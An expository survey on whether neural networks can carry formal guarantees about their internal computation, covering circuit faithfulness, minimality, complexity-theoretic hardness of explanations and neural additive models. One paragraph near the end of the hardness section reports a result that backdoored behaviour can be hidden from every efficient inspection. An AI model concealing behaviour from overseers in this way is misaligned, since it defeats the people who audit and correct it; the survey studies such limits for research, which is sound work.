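# Provably interpretable neural networks: can a powerful model come with formal guarantees about its internal reasoning?

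## What it would mean to guarantee that a network is interpretable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a body of data. Such networks can write fluent text and predict the structure of proteins, but their developers almost never understand how they do it (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by studying what their parts do. Most of its evidence comes from experiments on samples of inputs. A guarantee is stronger than this evidence because it is a mathematically proved statement that holds for every input in a stated set, or for a stated distribution of inputs. Research on provably interpretable networks asks whether such guarantees are possible for a network's internal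 computation, and whether a network that has them can also perform well.

### The parts of a network

The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes a list of numbers as input. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of constants (the weights), adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to each resulting number. In the notation of *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet et al., 2020), layer i computes h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), where h⁽⁰⁾ is the input. The function f is often ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in h⁽ⁱ⁾ are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Activations vary with the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

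A network small enough to check by hand takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is always the larger of the two. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU passes x₁ − x₂ unchanged and the sum is x₁. If x₁ < x₂, the ReLU gives zero and the sum is x₂. Since x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), the added x₂ can go through the same layer, so three neurons are enough. Theorists use the maximum as a test case for how many layers a ReLU network needs, and *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) starts from this standard formula for the maximum.

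Large language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. Text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Together these vectors form the residual stream, which runs through the model from the first layer to the last. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe each block of the model by two additions to the stream:

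H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

Here Hₖ is the residual stream after block k. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP layer then works on each token separately. Ladner and Althoff consider attention fairly readable because the proportions express a relation between tokens, and they attribute most of the difficulty of interpretation to the MLPs.

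A single neuron rarely stands for a single concept, and may respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that they take to stand for one concept each. One proposed explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated inputs is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues explain in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that, on this view, an ordinary network approximates a much larger and less tangled one. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, layers or attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer).

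A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out one behaviour, such as deciding whether a string in a Python program should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, also called patching, in which they fix the components outside the circuit at substitute values and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. The substitute may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another input, and the result can depend on which one the researcher picks.

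### Why an exact description is not enough

A network's weights give a complete and exact description of its computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers also work under conditions a natural scientist would envy, since they can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene on any part of the network at any moment. Yet they still don't understand the network. If "interpretable" only required a correct description of the computation, every network would qualify, because its weights already provide one.

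In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) complain that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and their own definition shows why one is hard to formulate. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit whose output stays within an error η of the circuit's output on a chosen task. Every circuit is then an interpretation of itself with zero error, which they admit is "not very useful". A single box labelled with the network's whole function also has zero error, but it shows none of the steps. To place an explanation between these extremes, they collect all the circuits that would count as implementations of it and measure the largest distance between any two. This distance, which they call interpretive compression, can be zero when the explanation is the circuit itself and is greatest for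 the single box.

An explanation therefore has to be shorter than the network or easier to use. Shortness alone is not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. People also mean different things by "short". *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

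The maximum function shows that a formula for a network can be exact but hard to understand. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, searched by computer for two-layer networks that return the largest of up to eight numbers. Their formula for five numbers adds up seven families of terms with coefficients such as −2/5, 1/30 and 1/120. For eight numbers they had to solve a system of 21,953 linear equations in 193,623 unknowns. The formulas are exact for all real inputs and specify what both layers compute, but it is hard to see from them why the terms add up to the maximum. Myrisiotis later found a formula for six numbers with 39 absolute-value terms arranged around a hexagon, and the cancellations are local enough for a person to follow on paper. The resulting network has 17 neurons in one hidden layer and 41 in the other. It was already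 known that two layers suffice for six numbers. Myrisiotis added an explanation that a reader can keep in mind, but neither theorem's statement includes a measure of how easy the construction is to understand.

### Four properties that a proof can establish

Nobody can prove that a network is "interpretable", so researchers prove more specific properties. The rest of this report depends on four of them: faithfulness within a stated error, small size, the ability to answer questions about the model with little computation, and a performance bound derived from an explanation.

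**Faithfulness.** Trained weights are not round numbers like those of the maximum network above. Suppose training had left the first weight at 1.01 instead of 1. The same two cases show that the network now computes max(1.01·x₁, x₂), so the explanation "it takes the maximum" is strictly false. Changing one of two numbers changes the larger of them by at most the same amount, so the error is at most 0.01·|x₁|. On the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the explanation is accurate to within 0.01, and the error reaches that bound at (1, 0). On the whole plane the error has no upper bound. At x₁ = 1,000 and x₂ = 0, for example, it is 10. Spot checks could easily miss the error, because the network's output is exactly the maximum on just under half of the unit square (wherever x₂ ≥ 1.01·x₁).

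A claim of faithfulness thus needs an error δ and a set of inputs Z. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the requirement for circuits as

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_G is the whole network and f_C is the circuit with everything else frozen at fixed values. Their Z is a continuous set, typically a collection of small balls around chosen inputs, so no amount of sampling can settle the matter. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in such a set. They also define a separate requirement for the substitute values: the circuit must stay within δ whatever activations the frozen components could have taken on inputs from the region. Ladner and Althoff state a condition of the same form for replacement networks, which are sparser and more readable networks trained to imitate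 part of a model.

**Small size.** Most researchers assume that a smaller circuit is easier to read, and Gao and colleagues use the number of connections in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability. Proving that a circuit is as small as possible requires a definition of "as small as possible", and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four. Under the weakest, the circuit has at least one component that it needs to remain faithful. The second requires this of every individual component. The third requires it of every group of components, because a circuit may remain faithful when two components are removed together even if removing either alone would make it unfaithful. The strongest requires that no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

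The imperfect maximum network has three neurons, which compute ReLU(1.01·x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). On the unit square x₂ is never negative, so ReLU(−x₂) is always zero and deleting that neuron changes no output. With deleted neurons set to zero and δ = 0.01, the remaining pair is minimal in the strongest sense. On the whole plane all three neurons are necessary, so minimal size, like error, depends on the set of inputs.

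**Answers that are easy to compute.** Barceló and colleagues consider questions about a single decision of a yes-or-no classifier. What is the smallest number of input entries you would have to flip to reverse the decision? Which few entries settle it, whatever the others are? If some entries are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? For a given question, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class falls in a provably or presumably easier category of computational problem. The explanation of the maximum network makes questions like these easy to answer. For example, at the input (0.2, 0.8), the formula max(1.01·x₁, x₂) shows after one division that x₁ must rise to 0.8/1.01, or about 0.792, before the output starts to change. For arbitrary networks, such questions can be intractable in the worst case.

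**Performance bounds.** *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to help prove that its average score is at least some number b. For the small network, suppose both inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit square and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.005 of the true maximum. The error is at most 0.01·x₁, so every input with x₁ ≤ 0.5 gets a correct answer. This proves that the accuracy is at least 50% without running the network. A more careful calculation of the areas puts the true accuracy at about 62%, so this one-line argument gives a bound about 12 percentage points below the true value.

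Gross and colleagues describe the two extremes of this trade-off. A proof that uses no information about the model can conclude only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is a vacuous bound. A brute-force proof runs the model on every possible input and gets the exact accuracy, but the computation soon becomes infeasible. An explanation is useful to the extent that it allows a tight bound to be proved with much less computation than brute force. The proof has to assume the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a poor bound. This seems to be the most demanding of the four tests, because it penalises an explanation both for being long and for being wrong. But it tests usefulness for only one purpose, and the brute-force proof passes with a perfect bound while providing no insight into the model.

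### Where the human comes in

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. None of the four properties is understanding in this sense, because understanding is an ability of a person, and testing for it requires an experiment with people.

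In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) come closest to including the person in a theorem. They call a model interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input into those terms and having the user reason from there. The definition is precise, but it represents the user as a mathematical function, so a proof would hold for an actual person only as far as the function describes that person. Barbiero and colleagues also accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, and that a naive check needs a table of every possible input. For a picture of 100 black or white pixels, that table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰.

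Other researchers acknowledge that they are substituting a formal measure for human understanding. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions in the literature refer to people in a subjective way. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy", and they spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them. A theorem can establish that a description is accurate and small, but people will probably always have to read it to check that they can understand it.

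### One network or a whole class, outputs or insides

A guarantee may concern a single trained network or a model class, meaning all networks that share an architecture and its constraints, whatever their weights. Both kinds are possible for the maximum example. For every real number a, the network ReLU(a·x₁ − x₂) + x₂ computes max(a·x₁, x₂). This theorem covers the whole class, so it holds for whatever value training gives a. The statement "the network computes the maximum to within 0.01 on the unit square" is true only when a lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so someone has to check the trained weight before asserting it. A class guarantee applies to every new model in the class without a new proof, but it doesn't establish what the model has learned. A guarantee for a single network can describe the learned behaviour, but the work has to be redone after each round of training.

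A guarantee can combine a proof about a class of networks with a calculation on one member. Gross and colleagues first prove that a certain calculation on the weights gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any model with a given architecture, then run it on one particular model to get a number. In the negative results of Barceló and colleagues, a question is hard for a class if, under standard assumptions, no efficient method answers it for every network in the class. The question may still be easy to answer for many of those networks.

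Proofs about a network's outputs also differ from proofs about its internal computation. Neural network verification is an established field, but its standard problem concerns only inputs and outputs. As Hadad and colleagues state it, the task is to show that no input meeting a given condition produces an output meeting a given unsafe condition. Such a proof can be very valuable without revealing anything about how the network works. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ return the same answer for every pair of numbers, but at (0.8, 0.3) the ReLU term is 0.5 in the first formula and 0 in the second. No theorem about outputs could distinguish these two networks, even though only the first has a neuron that computes the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it does not.

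Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model agree on outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Much of what circuit researchers call faithfulness is behavioural. For instance, Hadad and colleagues' inequality compares final outputs, although the circuit is made of the network's own components and so gives some information about its internals. Ladner and Althoff's condition compares activations at a given layer, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness, but even then a second explanation might fit equally well.

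### Why capability has to be part of the question

A network that returns zero for every input satisfies all the properties above. The explanation "it returns zero" has no error on any set of inputs, the circuit has no components, every question about the network can be answered immediately, and anyone can work out its exact score on a task. But this isn't evidence that powerful models can be interpretable. Linear models and small decision trees are more capable, and people use them, but guarantees about them also don't show whether a model can be interpretable and still do the tasks that made large networks interesting.

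A guarantee of interpretability needs to come with a measure of capability. For language models, the usual measure is prediction loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Scores on particular tasks are the other common measure. Gao and colleagues measure capability by loss on the training data's general distribution and interpretability by average circuit size on 20 simple Python tasks. This lets them compare a restricted model with an ordinary one at equal loss, since otherwise a small circuit might only reflect a model that does little.

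An interpretable model may lack capability because it is small or because its architecture is restricted, and these limits call for different responses. Gross and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with no MLP that finds the largest of four numbers. Their proof method might extend to larger models, though nothing guarantees that the proofs will stay short or the bounds tight. With a restricted architecture, the constraint that makes the model readable may reduce its capability, and Gao and colleagues judge that their sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A convincing positive answer would need a single model with both a proved statement about its internal computation, specifying the error and the set of inputs, and a loss or task score close to that of an unrestricted network using similar compute.

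## How hard it is to explain an arbitrary network

A network whose input has a few hundred yes-or-no entries has too many possible inputs to run them all. A useful guarantee therefore depends on a shortcut, and complexity theory studies when shortcuts exist. For networks with unrestricted weights, most of the results are discouraging.

### Classes of difficulty

P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) contains problems of the form "is there an X for which every Y passes an easy test?", where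 even checking a proposed X can be slow. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that hard problems lack fast methods. But *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) explains that a polynomial-time algorithm for even one NP-hard problem would imply P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. The hardness results below all depend on that belief or a similar one.

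### Three questions about one decision

A small model can illustrate the three questions that Barceló and colleagues ask about a single decision. Suppose a lender's model has three yes-or-no inputs, for steady income (x₁), a guarantor (x₂) and collateral (x₃), and approves a loan when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3. This model is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. It requires steady income and at least one of the other two. An applicant who has all three scores 4 and gets the loan.

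What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Removing the income lowers the score to 2, so one change is enough.

The smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set of entries that settles the decision whatever the others are. Here it has two entries, because income and a guarantor together score 3 whatever the collateral, and no smaller set is enough. The empty set fails because an applicant with nothing is refused. Income alone fails because (1, 0, 0) scores only 2, a guarantor alone fails at (0, 1, 0), and collateral alone fails at (0, 0, 1).

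The remaining question is how many completions lead to a given decision. If the lender knows only that the applicant has an income, there are four ways to fill in the other entries, and three of them lead to approval.

With 100 entries, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate reasons of size ten, and each leaves 2⁹⁰ completions to check. For a perceptron, you can avoid this search by ranking the entries by how much each one supports the decision, keeping the top ten, and checking whether the decision stays the same when all the others take their worst values. For a decision tree, checking a proposed reason is easy, because you can discard the branches that contradict the fixed entries and see whether the remaining leaves agree, but finding the smallest reason is still hard. Barceló and colleagues' full results are as follows.

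| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are hard to explain because they can implement any logical circuit. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, so a network of similar size can compute any logical formula, outputting "yes" exactly when the formula is true. When the network outputs "no" on some input, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output only if the formula is false on every input. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can ever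 be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

The table supports the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models. Questions about the smallest sufficient reason are easier to answer for perceptrons, while counting is easier for trees. The difficulty of counting for perceptrons is fairly mild, since it disappears if the weights are small whole numbers, and a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as one likes. Neither is true of multilayer networks.

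These classes cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. To compare them more finely, Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, the study of whether a problem becomes manageable when some quantity k is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows explosively only with k, as in 2ᵏ·n. Under an assumption from this theory, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they prove that the smallest-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The gap between 6 and 36 is wide because the proof is not tight, so the theorem doesn't show whether adding a single layer makes the question harder.

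### Finding circuits inside a network

All of these questions concern inputs and outputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) carried out the first systematic study of the computational complexity of similar questions about a network's internal parts. They treat each neuron of a multilayer perceptron as a unit and call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are deleted. They consider both circuits that must do this only for given inputs and circuits that must do it for every possible input.

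| Task | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons that switch the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

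Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding sufficient circuits stays fixed-parameter intractable even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit are all small. Only the network's width is left to grow. In a search for ten neurons in a network of 10,000, for example, testing one candidate on one input takes a single run, but there are about 3 × 10³³ candidates. Under the standard assumption of parameterized complexity, their theorem implies that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network. They also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, so settling for a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either.

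Some more modest tasks are in P. One is finding neurons that respond above a threshold to every input in one set and below it to every input in another, which only requires running the network on both sets and reading off the activations. Another is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains one known neuron whose removal stops it from doing so. Quasi-minimality is the weakest of the four kinds of minimality that Hadad and colleagues distinguish.

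Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes little computation, at most one run per neuron. The search deletes neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right output, so if the empty one does not, some deletion must turn a right output into a wrong one. The neurons present just before that deletion form the circuit, and the neuron deleted at that step is its breaking point. However, the circuit may also contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

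Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A method proposed by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 tests components one by one and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. On this account, researchers should expect some circuits to have superfluous parts and others to match the network on the test data but fail elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, although the theorems require a circuit to match the network's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much easier the search would be if small errors were allowed, such as the δ of the previous section.

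### Two linear models, or a few trees

A perceptron is easy to explain in most respects and a multilayer network is not. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows how little has to be added to a perceptron before explanation becomes hard. It studies ensembles, in which several models vote on each decision. With only two linear models, finding the smallest change that flips the decision is already NP-complete. Two linear models can together test whether a weighted sum equals T, because one can check that it is at least T and the other that it is at most T. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly T is a classic NP-complete problem. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

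Ensembles of decision trees behave differently. If there are k trees with at most m leaves each, an algorithm can go through every way of picking one leaf per tree, and there are at most mᵏ of these. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. A hundred trees with ten leaves each give 10¹⁰⁰. For a fixed number of trees, most of the questions that Bassan and colleagues consider are therefore in P, the exception being the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard for one tree. They advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees in preference to many shallow ones. A person reading the trees might well prefer the opposite, so ease of computation and ease of reading can come apart. (Additive models, which sum separate functions of their inputs, have a complexity profile of their own.)

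### Which inputs an explanation has to cover

A sufficient reason must hold for every way of filling in the other entries, including combinations that would never occur. In an image classifier, most of these combinations are noise. The requirement can be relaxed to cover only realistic inputs, but Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain* that this can make the problem harder. They assume that a second model, the detector, identifies which inputs are realistic. Under mild conditions, explaining the classifier is then at least as hard as explaining the detector. If the classifier is a decision tree and the detector is a multilayer network, finding the smallest change goes from P to NP-complete, and counting completions goes from P to #P-complete. Even when both models are perceptrons, the result is an NP-complete problem, which is proved with the same trick of bounding a sum from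 above and below.

A fixed dataset can take the place of the detector. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets S of input entries that satisfy

average over x of Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on S ) ≥ δ,

where x and z both come from the dataset. The condition means that, on average, knowing the entries in S predicts the model's decision with probability at least δ. They prove that this average never falls when S gains an entry. An algorithm can therefore start with all the entries and drop them one at a time, keeping each deletion that leaves the average at δ or above. When no further deletion works, no smaller part of the remaining set satisfies the condition. The method runs in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network.

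The same approach fails for a single decision, because fixing another entry can lower the probability. For example, a lender may approve 90% of all applicants but only half of those who share one applicant's postcode. Bassan, Huang and Katz find that the corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard.

The guarantee in the positive result covers only the dataset. If a few entries happen to be enough to distinguish every row of the dataset, they form a perfect explanation by this definition, however little the network uses them. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of inputs matters. Simas took a trained digit classifier whose input consists of sixteen image blocks with four possible values each, and asked how many blocks are needed to recover all its decisions. Eleven blocks are enough for 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed for all 4¹⁶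 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

Simas's paper considers the general task of proving that a model is needlessly complex, meaning that it reads an input it could do without. If the model is given as a compact circuit, this is coNP-complete even for a single input and two possible decisions. Adding an input requires no such proof, which explains the paper's title. The digit classifier was tractable because it had the structure of a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs with one prediction, so Simas could compare pairs of boxes instead of checking all 4.3 billion possible inputs. An arbitrary circuit computing the same function would not have supplied these boxes.

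### Whether a shallow tree could replace the network

Since trees are so much easier to question, one could try to approximate a network with a small tree and study that. Whether such a tree exists is a separate matter from the cost of finding it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, address only its existence. They fix a yes-or-no function and a family of simple tests for the tree to use at its branches, and measure complexity by the tree's depth. If the family is simple in a technical sense (it has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points it can label in every possible way), they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

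- Some data distribution and accuracy level exist for which no tree works.
- Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula bounds the depth they need in terms of the accuracy.
- A single constant depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

A disk in the plane illustrates all of them. If the tests use only vertical lines, no tree can approximate the disk well, because every point on a vertical line gets the same output. If the tests can use lines in any direction, the approximation can be arbitrarily good, but the tree must grow deeper and deeper when the data are concentrated near the edge of the disk. If no data fall within a thin ring around the edge, the boundary of a polygon fits inside the ring, and the polygon's fixed number of sides gives the tree a fixed depth.

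Surprisingly, there is no intermediate case, such as a depth that must grow slowly as the accuracy improves. The proof starts from trees of some depth d that beat coin-flipping by a fixed margin on every distribution. A majority vote among a fixed number r of these trees is correct on every point in a representative sample, and stacking the r trees gives one tree of depth r·d. If no such d exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves the margin, and a mixture of these distributions rules out any proposed bound.

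This is of limited help for interpretability. On inputs with n yes-or-no entries, every function has a tree of depth n that checks every entry, and that tree may have 2ⁿ leaves. The constant is useful only when it is small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is. The tree also need not resemble the network's internal computation, because it only has to match the network's outputs.

### From "hard" to "impossible"

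The theorems rule out only a fast method that works for every network in a class, so guarantees about powerful networks may still be possible. The proofs use networks built specially from logical formulas or lists of numbers, and training on text or images may never produce anything similar. Barceló et al. and Amir et al. both list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

A guarantee may still be feasible in practice, because it requires solving the problem only for one trained network. SAT solvers often succeed on large instances even though satisfiability is NP-complete, and researchers already use them to compute exact explanations for tree ensembles. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the same solvers could be used on the NP-complete circuit problems, but that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete ones have no efficient translation into satisfiability.

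In reply to the worst-case objection, Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they argue that the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence seems fairly weak. A heuristic can fail because it optimises the wrong thing, or because the network has no small circuit for the behaviour, and neither would show that the search is intrinsically hard. Their stronger point is that even if trained networks do have such structure, someone has to specify it before an algorithm can exploit it with a guarantee. Until then, a method that succeeds on one network may fail on the next.

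Another response is to accept an explanation larger than the smallest one. Artelt and colleagues show that, for several kinds of explanation, even coming within a given factor of the smallest is hard in the worst case, so approximation does not solve the problem in general. But a guarantee does not require the smallest explanation, and a circuit with twice as many neurons as necessary can still be provably faithful. The guarantee does require checking that the explanation holds on every input in the stated set, and for sufficient reasons in multilayer networks this check alone is coNP-complete.

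A model can also be hard to understand even when questions about it are easy to answer. Most of the questions above can be answered quickly for a decision tree with a million leaves, yet nobody could hold that tree in mind. These results are best read as a guide to where a proof will need additional structure, which may happen to be present in a trained network or may be put there by the designer.

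Some such help is unavoidable for networks in general. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some functions can hide a behaviour from every efficient inspection. No efficient method can therefore be guaranteed to expose hidden behaviour in all networks. A restricted class of models may exclude those functions, as decision trees of moderate size do when inputs are uniformly random.

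## Networks built from additive parts or named concepts

One of the oldest ways to restrict a model is to give each input its own curve and add up the results. Statisticians have fitted such additive models since the 1980s. The neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a small neural network for each curve:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and the network fᵢ receives only the input xᵢ. For a yes-or-no decision, the output is yes when the sum is at least zero. The lender's rule in the previous section is an additive model whose curves are straight lines. In a neural version, the score could rise with income up to some level and then flatten out. Because each fᵢ has a single input, you can plot it, and the n plots together with b describe the model completely.

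### Provably smallest explanations

The plots don't immediately show which inputs were enough to produce a particular decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient set of inputs. This set is the smallest sufficient reason from the previous section, except that the other inputs vary only within a given distance of their actual values.

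Suppose an applicant scores 3 points above the approval threshold. Varying input A can lower the score by at most 2.5, B by 1.2, C by 1.0 and D by 0.7. The inputs don't interact, so these drops add up. Leaving B, C and D free lowers the score by at most 2.9, so fixing A alone guarantees approval. The standard method for general networks starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If it frees A first, only 0.5 of the margin remains and it can't free anything else. It then returns B, C and D. None of these can be dropped from the set, but the set is three times as large as necessary.

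As with a perceptron, the solution is to free the inputs with the smallest possible drops first. Finding the exact drops can be expensive, but the algorithm only needs their order:

1. For each curve, a verifier computes rough lower and upper bounds over the allowed range. The curves can be processed in parallel.
2. The algorithm asks the verifier whether the curve stays above the midpoint of the current bounds. Either answer halves the interval that contains the curve's minimum.
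3. It repeats this until the intervals for different inputs' drops no longer overlap, which gives a ranking.
4. It then searches the ranking by halves, asking the verifier whether fixing the top m inputs is sufficient for the whole model, until it finds the smallest m that works.

The resulting set is the smallest possible because swapping a fixed input for a higher-ranked free one always keeps a sufficient set sufficient. Therefore, if any set of m inputs is sufficient, the m highest-ranked inputs are too.

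For each curve, the number of queries in steps 1 to 3 grows with the logarithm of R/ξ, where R is the width of the initial bounds and ξ is the gap between an input's drop and those of its neighbours in the ranking. For n inputs, step 4 takes about log₂ n queries to the whole model. With 30 inputs that is about five queries, whereas an exhaustive search might have to check about a billion (2³⁰) sets. If two inputs are almost equally important, ξ is close to zero and the logarithm is large. For ReLU networks, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues prove that the number of queries still grows at most linearly with the number of bits needed to write down the model.

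They compared the algorithm with the standard method on three tabular datasets, trying two orders for freeing the inputs. The table shows the average number of inputs in an explanation and the average time to find one.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Standard, in listed order | Standard, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 16.6 inputs, 635 s | 16.3 inputs, 637 s |
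| Credit | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 12.4 inputs, 474 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 inputs, 318 s | 15.6 inputs, 146 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |

The new algorithm was much faster on two datasets and slower on the third. On Credit, a good ordering made the standard method's explanations almost as small as the new algorithm's, but with no proof that they were the smallest.

People usually draw an additive model's plots from sampled points, which is risky because a curve can have a narrow dip between two samples, and a single missed dip may be enough to reverse the decision. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of these explanations on Credit and 25% on HELOC.

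### Questions that stay hard

Other questions about additive models remain difficult. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out the complexity of answering them for several kinds of curve and input. Splines, the traditional choice of curve, are cubic polynomials joined end to end. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

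| Question | Few possible values per input, any curves | Continuous inputs, splines | Continuous inputs, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason, or find the smallest | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Whether an input never matters | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
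| Shapley values for a numerical output | P | P | #P-complete |

With yes-or-no inputs, each curve has only two points, so a neural additive model is just a perceptron. The first column therefore matches the earlier results for perceptrons, including the hardness of counting. The neural curves matter only when inputs can take more values. The output of a deep network with one input can zigzag exponentially many times, so finding its lowest point is hard in the worst case. The 2026 algorithm uses the verifier for this step, which is feasible because each network is small.

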